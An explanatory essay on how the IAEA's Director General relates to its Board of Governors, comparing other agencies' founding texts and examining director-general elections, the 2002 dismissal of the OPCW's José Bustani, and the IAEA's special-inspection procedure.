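# How the powers of an international agency's chief executive relate to its governing board

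## Boards, directors-general and secretariats

International technical agencies are bodies that governments set up by treaty to do a specialised job, such as checking that reactors are not used to supply weapons programmes or agreeing common rules for air traffic. In most of them, all the member states meet in a conference, usually once a year, and a smaller board of member states governs between those meetings. A permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily work under a chief executive, usually called the director-general. The founding treaty normally ranks the board above the director-general, but the director-general runs the staff, holds the information and often acts before the board does.

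In 2020, Iran refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit places where they suspected it had used nuclear material without declaring it. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, could not force Iran to admit them, but he could report the refusal to the agency's Board of Governors, which he did in March and again in June, when he spoke of "serious concern". The Board then adopted a resolution that called on Iran to comply. By September Grossi could report that Iran had agreed to open one of two blocked sites, according to the chronology in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Only the Board could pass judgment on Iran's conduct, but its member governments relied on what Grossi told them, apart from anything their own intelligence services had found. When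 inspectors suspect a violation, how far may a director general go before the member states have to decide?

### The three organs at the IAEA

The General Conference consists of all the agency's members, each with one vote. There were 182 members in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026). Under the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, the Conference elects most of the Board, approves the Director General's appointment, and either approves the budget or returns it to the Board with recommendations. It may discuss anything within the Statute's scope but can mostly only make recommendations. The Board has authority "to carry out the functions of the Agency", subject to its responsibilities to the Conference.

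The early drafters wanted an even stronger Board. Their text would have given it "complete authority" over the agency's functions and policies, according to *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* (2024) by Kim Fyhr, a nuclear counsellor at Finland's mission in Vienna. The Conference gained power only when more states joined the negotiations. Fyhr compares the Conference to a parliament and the Board to a government, but largely withdraws the comparison because the Conference cannot remove the Board.

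The Board has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. In practice this fills 13 seats, largely with the same nuclear powers every year. The Conference elects the other 22 members to two-year terms under regional quotas, eleven each September. A state that has just held one of the twenty main elected seats cannot hold one again in the next term. Most elected governors therefore leave after two years, while a director-general has a four-year term and may get another.

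Board membership has been contentious since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of negotiation, during which the Board grew from 23 seats to 35. An amendment that would change its composition again still needs more ratifications to take effect. Twelve member states belong to none of the Statute's regional groups and so cannot sit on the Board.

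Two thirds of the Board, or 24 members, make a quorum. Most decisions need only a simple majority of those present and voting, and a member that abstains does not count as voting. With 24 governors present and no abstentions, 13 votes therefore carry a resolution, and abstentions lower that number. The budget needs a two-thirds majority. For decades the Board seldom voted because its diplomats preferred consensus, a habit they called the "Vienna Spirit". Fyhr reports that votes have become more common in recent years. Voting allows a majority to give the Director General an instruction that a large minority opposes, which a single unwilling government could hold up under consensus.

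The Secretariat works year-round, while the Board generally meets five times a year. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* lists some 2,560 staff in six departments, including the Department of Safeguards, which employs the inspectors. Much of what the Board sees at its meetings comes from the staff it oversees. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Director General prepares the provisional agenda. The office that services the Board's meetings and the legal office both report to him. The legal office also advises the Board's chair, who changes every year, on points of procedure.

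### What safeguards are

Safeguards put the most strain on this arrangement. They are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the IAEA uses to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The agency has no general right to enter a country, so it relies on the state's consent, usually given through a comprehensive safeguards agreement modelled on the IAEA document INFCIRC/153. States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons conclude these agreements, as do members of regional nuclear-weapon-free zones.

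Under such an agreement, a state declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities to the agency and places it under safeguards. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site. The staff then assess whether the declaration is correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to assess because the staff must look for things the state has not declared. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors stronger methods for that search.

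The Board approves each agreement and supervises safeguards in general. The staff do the rest, on a scale that no committee of ambassadors could follow in detail. They spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the past year, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to figures that Grossi gave the UN Security Council in October 2026 and that appear in Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*.

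At the IAEA, the Director General is responsible for technical conclusions about evidence, and the Board for legal ones. In November 2026, Director General Grossi told the Board that unless Iran supplied information and access, the agency could not conclude that the country's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use (Haberler, *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi*, 2026). Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board makes the formal finding that a state has broken its obligations.

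### Article VII, clause by clause

One short article of the IAEA Statute sets out the Director General's legal position. Under paragraph A, the Board appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval, to head the staff for four years. The Statute has no clause on removal. Paragraph A also calls the Director General the "chief administrative officer of the Agency", which taken literally means the person who runs the office. The paragraph does not mention policy, diplomacy or the interpretation of treaties, though directors-general do all three.

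The main provision on this relation is paragraph B, which makes the Director General responsible for "the appointment, organization, and functioning of the staff", so inspectors take their orders from him and no government can place its own nominee in a post. The same sentence places him "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board of Governors". The Statute does not define "authority" or "control", but on a natural reading, authority means that the Board can tell him what to do, and control means that it can also check and correct how he does it. He must also perform his duties in accordance with regulations that the Board adopts.

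Under paragraphs C to E, the Director General hires the staff, but the Board writes the regulations on pay, terms and dismissal, within general rules that the Conference approves. The agency must keep its permanent staff to a minimum and recruit above all for efficiency, technical competence and integrity, while also considering geography and members' contributions.

Paragraph F points the other way. It forbids the Director General and his staff to ask for orders, or to take them, from "any source external to the Agency". They must keep industrial secrets and other confidential information that they learn on the job. Each member state takes on a matching duty to respect the international character of their work and not to seek to influence them in it. (Paragraph G adds only that "staff" includes guards.)

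### One master, thirty-five governments

Paragraphs B and F are easy to reconcile in principle because the Board is an organ of the agency, so its instructions come from inside. A government is outside the agency, even if its ambassador sits on the Board. The 35 governments may therefore instruct Grossi collectively through the Board, but not individually. He must carry out a resolution that passes by 18 votes to 17. If the foreign ministers of all 18 majority states later call him to explain what they meant, he must not treat their explanations as instructions.

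An ambassador who votes on the Board may also have lunch with the Director General, and nobody has marked the point at which ordinary diplomacy becomes an attempt to influence him. Public demands are easier to judge. At the General Conference in September 2026, Alexei Likhachev, head of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, said the agency should say who was responsible for attacks on nuclear plants instead of merely recording them, as Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reported. Such a speech in open session is normal, since the Conference may discuss any matter within the Statute. The same demand made in a private meeting, with some threat behind it, would come much closer to what paragraph F forbids.

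Grossi's conduct that month shows how a director-general can try to satisfy both paragraphs. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted a Board resolution to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Mejor Informado's *Grossi reclamó a Irán acceso a sus plantas nucleares*. When journalists asked Grossi how the resolution would affect the agency's work, he replied that he was neutral on the Board's resolutions and would have to keep working on Iran whatever the text contained, according to Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi* (2026). The following week the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the Conference that the Board had made the referral. Grossi's neutrality is partly a legal position and partly self-protection, because he needs Iran to readmit his inspectors and cannot risk appearing to have helped write the referral.

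Paragraph B also has a gap that no wording could close, because the Board controls the Director General only when it can assemble a majority. If the Board is split, has not met, or has adopted a text vague enough for all its members to accept, he must decide what to do without a new instruction, even if he decides only to wait. Paragraph F bars him from seeking instructions elsewhere.

### How other founding texts put it

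Four other texts show that the Vienna wording was a choice. They are Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which established the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague; the 1946 *Constitution of the World Health Organization*; the 1944 Chicago Convention (available in the legal database PacLII), which established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); and Chapter XV of the Charter of the United Nations, which covers the Secretary-General.

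| Founding text | Who appoints the chief executive | Relation to the governing body |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | The Board, with the Conference's approval | "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The Conference, on the Executive Council's recommendation | "responsible to the Conference and the Executive Council" for the staff and its work |
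| WHO Constitution | The Health Assembly, on the Board's nomination | "subject to the authority of the Board" |
| Chicago Convention, in PacLII | The Council | The Council decides how the appointment is made and how it ends |
| Charter of the United Nations | The General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | No clause of subordination; the Secretary-General performs functions that the main organs entrust to him |

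The IAEA's formula is the strictest of the five, but the wording probably matters less than which body each treaty assigns the work to. The IAEA's Board has authority to carry out the agency's functions, and the staff work under it. The Chemical Weapons Convention assigns verification directly to the Technical Secretariat, which "shall carry out the verification measures" under the Executive Council's supervision. The secretariat must also inform the Council of any doubt about compliance that arises in its verification work and that it has been unable to resolve with the state concerned, so the director-general has no discretion to withhold such a doubt.

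The OPCW's Council also finds it harder to act than the IAEA's Board. Its substantive decisions need two thirds of all 41 members (28 votes), so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. At the IAEA, 13 votes can be enough. On paper, then, the IAEA's Board can give orders to its Director General more easily than the OPCW's Council can.

The WHO's Director-General is its "chief technical and administrative officer", a wider title than that of the IAEA's Director General. But the WHO's Board holds the power to take emergency measures, and it "may authorize" the Director-General to take the steps needed against an epidemic. Governments appoint the Board's 34 members, who should be technically qualified in health.

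ICAO divides the top job between two officials. Its Council, a permanent body, elects its own President for three years. The President need not be chosen from among the national representatives and has no vote, but convenes the Council, represents it and carries out tasks it assigns. The Council separately appoints a Secretary General as "chief executive officer". The ban on outside instructions covers both. The President is therefore an international official who speaks for the Council between its decisions but does not run the staff. The IAEA has no equivalent. Its Board's chair is a governor, usually an ambassador who answers to a government, and serves for one year. When the Board is not sitting, the Director General speaks publicly for the agency.

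The UN Secretary-General, like the IAEA's Director General, is called the "chief administrative officer", but no article in the Charter's chapter on the Secretariat places him under the authority of the Security Council or any other organ. Article 98 has him perform the functions that the main organs entrust to him. Article 99 also gives him his own power to bring to the Security Council "any matter which in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security. Article VII of the IAEA Statute gives the Director General no equivalent power. Where the Statute provides for notifying the Security Council, it assigns the duty to "the Agency" and does not make it depend on the Director General's personal opinion.

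All five texts ban outside instructions in nearly the same words. The United Nations Charter and the WHO's and OPCW's texts specifically mention "any government", while the IAEA's and ICAO's refer only to sources or authorities outside the organisation. The OPCW's text is the most exact about whom its officers answer to, making them "responsible only to the Conference and the Executive Council".

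### Why states delegate, and what they fear

Governments appoint the head of an international agency and agree not to instruct him individually, but keep him under their collective control. Economists and political scientists analyse such arrangements as a relation between a principal, who wants a task done, and an agent, who does it. The principal delegates because the agent has skill or time that the principal lacks. But the agent soon knows more than the principal about how the work is going, and may want different things. So the principal protects itself by choosing the agent with care, requiring reports, writing rules and controlling the money. Article VII and the budget clauses of the IAEA Statute provide for all of these safeguards.

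The standard account leaves out one reason states want an inspectorate to be independent. A shareholder would control a manager completely if it were easy, but states that set up an inspectorate would not want complete control even then, because much of the purpose is to get a report that other states will believe. A finding about Iran from American officials would persuade few of Iran's supporters, but the same finding has a better chance if it comes from staff who take no orders from Washington. Similarly, a government that would never let a rival's engineers into its enrichment plant may admit international ones who are bound to secrecy. Paragraph F therefore protects what the states wanted in the first place, and paragraph B protects them against the official they have made independent. Each paragraph weakens the other somewhat, however they are drafted.

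Lawyers frame the dispute as one between functionalism and constitutionalism. Fyhr works from functionalism, the theory that states confer well-defined functions on an organisation for their mutual benefit, and cites the international lawyer Jan Klabbers for the contrast. Functionalism leaves organisations room to grow, while under constitutionalism their legitimacy comes from control. Fyhr leans towards the member states, saying the agency exists for them "and not vice versa". This is a natural view from inside a national mission, and the Statute's text supports it. It fits the agency's practice less well, since Fyhr also calls the Director General "the single main protagonist" in the agency's work.

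The Board is also divided, and some of its members are themselves under inspection. According to NTI's membership list, Russia and Ukraine both had seats in 2023–24, while Grossi was reporting to the Board on the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant, which is Ukrainian but under Russian control. He could take instructions on the plant only from a body in which both governments had a vote.

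## Appointing and removing a director-general

The governments on the Board also choose the Director General, and every four years they decide whether to reappoint him. A government that dislikes his reports can try to deny him another term, but it may have to wait years for the chance. In 2002 the members of the OPCW dismissed their Director-General, José Bustani, three years before his term ended, although the Chemical Weapons Convention, like the IAEA Statute, has no clause on removal.

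### How the IAEA's Board chooses

The Statute only outlines the appointment process. The detailed steps, which the Board agreed on in June 1991, are in the IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991). In September of the year before an appointment, the Board authorises its chair to write to all member states, telling them that the term is ending and inviting nominations. In the same letter, the chair states whether the serving Director General is available for another term. If he is, he automatically becomes a candidate. Early the next year the chair circulates the names and consults governors informally, and in June the Board chooses. If the governors agree on one person, they need not vote. The Conference approves the appointment in September, and the new term begins around the start of December.

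If the governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do not agree on a director-general, they vote by secret ballot. The winner needs a two-thirds majority, as the budget does. *IAEA/March Board* (2009), a leaked cable from the US Mission to the UN in Vienna, noted that abstentions do not count here either. If none of the 35 governors abstains, the winner needs 24 votes, so any twelve governments can block a candidate.

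According to *The IAEA* (Rauf, 2019), the candidate with the fewest votes drops out after each round until two remain, and the governors then vote between those two up to three more times. If neither reaches two thirds, another round identifies a "leading candidate" by simple majority, and the governors vote yes or no on that person. If that candidate fails, they vote the same way on the runner-up. If both fail, the chair asks member states for new nominations, and the process starts again.

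Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official who served under two directors-general, thinks the yes-or-no stage is a mistake because it gives the candidates' supporters a reason to seek the missing votes. He writes that the process may have become open to vote swapping, promises of senior jobs and even government loans, though he names no case. In *Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads*, Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey (2009), inspectors from the UN system's oversight body, the Joint Inspection Unit, report similar allegations about elections in UN organisations generally. These include gifts, invitations to tour a country, and promises of recruitment or procurement. The inspectors recommended that governing bodies ban all of these.

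The rounds can be close, as they were in the 2019 election to replace Yukiya Amano, who had died in office that July. Ambassadors put paper ballots into a wooden box one by one while two lawyers watched, according to Mining Weekly's *The secretive election of the world's top nuclear peacekeeper*. In one early ballot Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador, had 15 votes to 14 for Cornel Feruta, the acting Director General, and five for Lassina Zerbo. After Zerbo was eliminated, Feruta led by 17 to 16, according to the IAEA's report of the voting. Grossi eventually won by 24 to 10, one vote more than he needed, since only 34 governors had backed either man. The Board then appointed him by acclamation at an open meeting, and a special session of the Conference approved the choice on 2 December, the day before he took office.

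### The OPCW's version

At the OPCW, where the Conference appoints on the Executive Council's recommendation, the term is also four years, but the Convention allows only one renewal. Substantive decisions in the Conference need two thirds of the members present and voting, whereas those in the Council need two thirds of all its members (Stanič, 2004, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*). Abstentions therefore work against a motion in the Council but have no effect in the Conference. This difference led to Bustani's removal in the spring of 2002.

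### Reappointment and independence

The IAEA does not limit the number of terms a Director General may serve. Sterling Cole, the first Director General, served one term, Sigvard Eklund five, Hans Blix four and Mohamed ElBaradei three. Yukiya Amano was in his third when he died.

The Philippines had tried unsuccessfully to change this in 1990 and 1991 by proposing a maximum of two consecutive terms. It was concerned about fairness between regions more than independence, because every Director General up to then had come from the United States or Sweden, and developing countries saw little chance of getting the post. France refused to support any limit. Most of the governors whom the chair consulted did not want to restrict the Board's future choices, and many thought that such a policy would require an amendment to the Statute. The Philippine governor replied, reasonably, that the Board had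 repeatedly reappointed Directors General without amending the Statute, so it could also stop at two terms without an amendment.

The argument for a term limit is that it protects the Director General's independence. A Director General who wants another term spends the current one reporting on, and to, the governments that will vote on his reappointment. Twelve of them can block it without giving a reason. A limit removes that pressure only in the last term, which is half of an eight-year tenure. However, it also means that the Board loses a good Director General after eight years, and he may spend his final term looking for his next job.

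Zahran and colleagues found that most UN organisations already had a two-term limit, and they recommended it for the rest. The Joint Inspection Unit (2012) repeated the recommendation to the IAEA. According to Rauf, the finalists in the 2009 election promised to serve no more than two terms, but the Board did not object when Amano began a third in 2017. Such a promise is evidently not binding if the Board chooses not to enforce it.

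In January 2005, the IAEA announced that ElBaradei, its director-general since 1997, was available for a third four-year term (IAEA, 2005). The United States opposed him because he had contradicted its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion and it considered him too lenient towards Iran. Publicly, it argued that two terms were enough for the head of any international agency. But no rival candidate came forward, and the United States could not assemble the third of the Board needed to block him. It gave up in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him.

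The United States could not remove ElBaradei by itself, but it needed only eleven allies to do so, and it did not have to prove that he had done anything wrong.

The election to replace him divided the Board more openly. In March 2009 Amano, who had the support of most Western governments, led Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa through six rounds over two days but did not reach two thirds, PBS (2009) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear watchdog agency fails to elect new chief* described a hardening split between industrial and developing countries over how to control atomic weapons and energy. The Board reopened nominations, and in July Amano beat Minty and a Spanish candidate, Luis Echávarri, with 23 votes, according to Modern Ghana's *Japanese official chosen to head UN atomic watchdog*. That was enough because the rule counts only votes cast, as Nuclear Engineering International (2009)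 noted, and at least one governor did not vote for either finalist. If all 35 governors had voted for one of the two, Amano would have needed 24 votes.

A Director General appointed this way owes his post to one side of the Board and has to persuade the other side that he does not work for his supporters. The two-thirds rule helps by forcing candidates to seek votes outside their own bloc, but it also encourages the kind of bargaining over posts that Rauf complains about.

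### Running for another office

Grossi is in his second term and has been campaigning in 2026 to succeed António Guterres, who leaves office as UN Secretary-General on 31 December. To win the Security Council's recommendation, a candidate needs at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). In practice, those five governments also sit on the IAEA's Board every year, so Grossi reports to them on Iran and the Zaporizhzhya plant while asking each of them not to veto his candidacy.

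Grossi has campaigned on his record at the agency. At a hustings in London in May he called the UN "absent" from the major wars and said his own experience had taught him that an international official could play a part in ending them, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026). But Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack in June 2025 by repeatedly saying that he could not be sure Iran's enrichment programme was entirely peaceful. In November 2026 a spokesman for its foreign ministry called the IAEA's reports "one-sided and biased" and blamed American and European influence, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026), which also cited a newspaper report that Beijing had ruled him out as too close to Washington.

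None of this proves that Grossi's candidacy has changed any report. His doubts about Iran follow from his inspectors' lack of access, and he was voicing them well over a year before the Council's vote. Pleasing Washington would not be enough either, since Russia or China could also veto him. If the rules give him any incentive, it is to be cautious towards all five permanent members. But the candidacy damages his credibility, because Iran can now describe any finding against it as a bid for an American vote, and nobody can prove otherwise.

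Few rules cover a serving head who runs for another post. When Zahran and colleagues surveyed the UN system in 2009, only the International Telecommunication Union had a formal procedure for staff who ran for its top posts, which was to put them on unpaid leave. Candidates in some other organisations had taken leave voluntarily. The inspectors doubted that a serving head could do the same, because somebody has to run the organisation. They preferred to extend codes of conduct to heads and to investigate breaches. But they were considering people who campaign inside their own organisation, and Grossi is running to lead a different one.

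He has lost support during the race. The Council's informal polls are secret, but the results leak. On 30 October nine members encouraged him and four discouraged him. On 20 November eight encouraged him and six, including three of the five permanent members, discouraged him, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that in the tenth and latest poll, on 30 November, seven members encouraged him and eight, again including three permanent members, discouraged him. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven members for her and four against, but two of those against were permanent members. By 4 December the Council had still not agreed on anyone.

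If Grossi loses, he goes back to reporting to a Board where the governments that rejected him hold seats. His term at the IAEA has another year left, and no rule prevents him from seeking a third term.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

The Conference appointed Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, as the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. Three years later it renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a second term that was to end on 12 May 2005. The United States supported the renewal. Since the Convention forbids a third term, no government could then threaten to oppose his reappointment. Governments that wanted him out had to wait until 2005, persuade him to resign or have him dismissed.

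By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani removed as director-general of the OPCW. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) lists its complaints. The OPCW was carrying out only 55 percent of its planned inspections that year, which Washington blamed on Bustani's financial mismanagement. He had tried to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee, which an American official called the last straw. Washington also alleged that he had threatened punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him, and that he had offered his inspectors for work in Iraq over the objections of member states.

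Bustani defended himself before the Conference on 21 April 2002, in a speech reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21* (2002). He said that the members had underfunded the organisation for three years and that the external auditor had found nothing wrong with the 2001 accounts. By his account, he had offered to submit to an independent inquiry, and his critics had refused. He said he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country and had turned down one government's demand for a copy of every inspection report. He had tried to bring Iraq into the Convention, he said, because the members had instructed him to seek universal membership. In his view, a few large contributors wanted a figurehead as director-general.

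Both sides agreed that the OPCW was short of money and was inspecting too little, but each blamed the other. An independent inquiry could have helped settle who was at fault, but the member states voted without one.

The campaign had started quietly in late January, when the United States, with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, approached Brazil to arrange Bustani's departure. He later called this a flagrant violation of the Convention, which bars governments from trying to influence the Director-General individually. On 28 February the American representative asked him to resign. He refused, and on 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council that invited him to leave by the end of the month. Seventeen members voted for it, short of the 28 it needed, while five voted against and eighteen abstained.

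The United States then called for a special session of the Conference. On 22 April the Conference voted by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to end Bustani's appointment immediately. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against. Abstentions did not count, so the motion needed only 37 of the 55 remaining votes. It would have failed a second time under the Council's counting method, because the 48 votes in favour came from slightly less than half of the 98 delegations that took part.

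Money probably helped to remove Bustani. The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani put the American contribution for that year at 12 million euros, half of it still unpaid, and asked the delegates whether six million was too high a price for their independence. Nobody can say how many of the 48 voted with the budget in mind. After the vote, an American official indicated that the United States would speed up payment of what it still owed.

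### What each side argued

In July 2002 Bustani took the OPCW to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a court in Geneva that hears employment disputes between many international organisations and their staff. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records both parties' arguments.

The OPCW's main argument was that the Tribunal could not hear the case. Under its staff regulations only staff members could appeal, and it said that staff members were people under the Director-General's authority, so Bustani, as Director-General, could not be one. Neither his letter of appointment nor the letter renewing it mentioned the Tribunal, whereas UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, had named the Tribunal in its director-general's contract in 1999. The OPCW's main reason was that the dismissal was a political decision by the organisation's highest political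 body. It asked the Tribunal to follow an earlier case, in which it had declined to review a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's governing conference. The OPCW also argued that Bustani could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration instead.

Bustani answered that he was clearly an official of the OPCW. Its agreement with the Netherlands, the host country, defined its officials as the Director-General and the staff, and his contract gave him benefits under the staff rules. He argued that the Conference acted as an employer when it appointed or dismissed a director-general, even if it also acted in other capacities, and that no other court would hear his case if the Tribunal refused.

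Bustani argued that the Conference had no power to dismiss him. The Convention authorised it to appoint a director-general and renew his term, and he took the lack of a removal clause to be deliberate. He held that a director-general was entitled to finish his term unless he committed a crime or something close to it. His contract allowed him to resign but did not allow the OPCW to terminate it. He also argued that the Conference could not act without the Council's recommendation, and the Council had rejected the motion against him. He said that he had not received proper reasons or a fair chance to answer them, and that the members had given in to political pressure.

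The OPCW replied that the Conference did have the power to dismiss Bustani, and that the loss of its members' confidence was reason enough because it endangered the working of the organisation. It denied that the Conference had overruled the Council, which had voted only on whether to invite him to resign. It also said that members had supported his renewal in 2000 only because there was no other candidate. Bustani pointed out that they had had a year to look for one, and that in 2002 they found his successor in two months.

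He asked for his salary and allowances for the rest of his term, about three years. He also asked for a million euros for distress, and promised to give that sum to the OPCW's programme for developing countries.

### Judgment 2232

The Tribunal ruled for Bustani in July 2003. It held that a director-general is an international civil servant, relying on the Convention's list of people who may not take instructions from governments, which consists of the Director-General, the inspectors and the other staff. UNESCO's clause had removed a doubt, but the heads of other organisations kept their rights even if their contracts had no such clause.

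It also rejected the argument that the dismissal could not be reviewed because it was political. Ending one official's appointment early is an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations", whatever the rank of the body that takes it. The earlier telecommunications case did not apply.

Staff members normally had to appeal to an internal Appeals Council before going to the Tribunal. Under that rule, Bustani would have had to take his challenge to the Conference's decision to a body set up under his own authority, then wait for his successor to rule on it. The judges found this inconceivable and let him come to them directly.

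The Tribunal rejected some of Bustani's arguments, finding that the members had convened the special session correctly and that the Conference had broad competence over the secretariat's affairs. But it called the stated reasons for removing him "extremely vague". The Conference's decision mentioned only a lack of confidence. The American representative had made specific charges in the debate, including poor financial management and the destruction of staff morale, and the judges assumed that the majority meant to endorse them.

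The judges treated the independence of international officials as an essential guarantee for both the organisations and the officials, and held that fixed terms help protect it. If the body that appoints a director-general could also dismiss him at its unfettered discretion, every holder of the post would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. The judges allowed removal for grave misconduct, but only after the director-general had been able to put up an effective defence before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had had "no procedural guarantee", so his dismissal breached both his contract and the general principles of international civil service law.

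The Tribunal set the decision aside and ordered the OPCW to pay him what he would have earned up to 12 May 2005, less a representation allowance and anything it had already paid him on his departure. It also awarded him 50,000 euros for moral injury, a twentieth of what he had asked for, and 5,000 euros in costs. Having reached this result, it did not examine his remaining pleas or decide whether the American threat to withhold money made the dismissal a misuse of authority, but it wrote that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at the "insistent request" of the United States.

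The ruling did not return Bustani to office. He had not asked for that, and his successor was already in the post. The members that voted to remove him kept the change they wanted, and the OPCW paid the compensation from a budget shared by all members, including the seven that had voted against. Three years of one salary is a small sum beside the 12 million euros that the United States owed for 2002 alone, so the compensation did not make an unlawful dismissal expensive for a large contributor.

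### Is loss of confidence enough?

The OPCW's main objection, that the judges had treated a political act as an employment dispute, is serious. Unlike an ordinary employee, a director-general decides how to use the inspectors, speaks for the organisation in public, and can frustrate the member states' policy if he disagrees with it. The Convention makes him responsible to the Conference and the Council. Responsibility normally means that he can lose the job, and a prime minister who loses a confidence vote cannot sue for the rest of the term. On this view, the members of an organisation must be able to judge whether its head still serves it, and judges who specialise in pensions and promotions are badly placed to second-guess them.

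*The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004), a law journal article, raises a related suspicion in its subtitle, "Constitutionalism in Disguise?" Constitutionalists, unlike functionalists, look for limits on organisations. The Tribunal's job is to enforce terms of employment, but in this case it limited what the highest body of a treaty organisation could do, partly on the basis of general principles.

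I find the jurisdiction part of this objection weaker than the rest.

 

The decision of 22 April ended one man's contract, whereas a resolution on telecommunications policy applies to every member. Courts commonly review decisions about individuals even where they decline to review general policy. The OPCW suggested negotiation and arbitration as alternative remedies, but both depended on the consent of the organisation that had just dismissed him.

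What counts as a good reason for removal is a harder question. The Tribunal named only grave misconduct. Suppose a director-general is honest but bad at the job, so that inspections fall by half and senior staff leave. On a strict reading of the judgment, the members must keep him until his term ends because he has committed no misconduct. They can still give him instructions and control his budget, but neither is much help against incompetence.

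The counterargument is that tenure gives no security if a majority can end it at will. Bustani told the Conference that his dismissal would put the head of every organisation at the mercy of one member state that disliked his "management style". The head of an inspectorate is especially exposed, because doing the job properly can anger powerful governments. The two-thirds rule protected Bustani less than it seemed to, because 43 governments abstained and left the outcome to the rest. Governments that hesitate to vote against a large contributor will often abstain.

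The IAEA could face the same dispute. It also accepts the Tribunal's jurisdiction over its staff, so a dismissed Director General could cite Judgment 2232. The OPCW's treaty requires a two-thirds majority for such a decision, but the IAEA's ordinary rule is a simple majority of those voting. If the IAEA's Board claimed a power to dismiss, it might therefore need fewer votes to remove a Director General than to appoint one.

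Rauf argues that the Director General serves at the Board's discretion on policy, money and management, and that the Board should set up performance reviews and a procedure for ending his service. But he says the Director General takes no direction on safeguards findings, and that any attempt to dismiss him over them would badly damage the agency. Zahran and colleagues had already recommended some measures of this kind: rules on misconduct by executive heads, investigators who report directly to the member states, and a possible termination allowance in every head's contract.

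A written procedure would answer much of the Tribunal's criticism, especially if it required specific charges, a hearing before outsiders and a vote of two thirds of all members. Rauf's distinction is harder to apply, because governments choose which complaints to put in writing. In its case against Bustani, the United States cited unpaid-for inspections and staff morale as well as his plans for Iraq. A Board that wanted to punish a Director General for his findings could probably also find fault with his management.

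## Special inspections at the IAEA

The reports that make a Director General unpopular often start with a request to see a place that a government has not declared. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, routine inspections normally cover only declared facilities, and within them only the points that the agency and the state have agreed on. A special inspection is either a visit in addition to the routine ones or access to information or places that routine inspections do not cover. Every comprehensive agreement allows special inspections, but a Director General has demanded one against a government's wishes only once, in North Korea in 1993.

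### Who acts at each step

North Korea's agreement follows the numbering of the model agreement, INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which went to all members after the North Korean case, reprints the relevant articles.

| Step | Who acts | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73: the agency considers its information "not adequate" | "The Agency", in practice the Director General | Nothing to refuse yet |
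| Article 77: the two sides consult "forthwith" about further access | The Director General and the state | The dispute procedure applies, or the Director General reports to the Board |
| Article 18: an action is "essential and urgent", and the state must take it without delay | The Board, "upon report of the Director General" | The Director General reports again, and the Board may make a finding |
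| Article 19, with Article XII.C of the Statute: the Board finds non-compliance, or finds that the agency cannot rule out diversion | The Board, on the Director General's information | The Board reports the state to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly |

Article 73 allows a special inspection when the agency considers that its information, including the state's own explanations, is not enough for it to do its job. The agency does not have to show that the state has hidden anything. The article does not specify which organ makes this judgment. In 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, made it himself and sent North Korea his request almost two weeks before he reported to the Board.

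The agency cannot force entry at any step. Article 77 gives it access to additional places only "in agreement with" the state. If they disagree, the agreement's ordinary dispute procedures apply, and a reluctant government could use them to delay access. Article 18 addresses this by allowing the Board to call for immediate action even while a dispute is pending. If the state still refuses, the agency's last resort is to report it to the Security Council.

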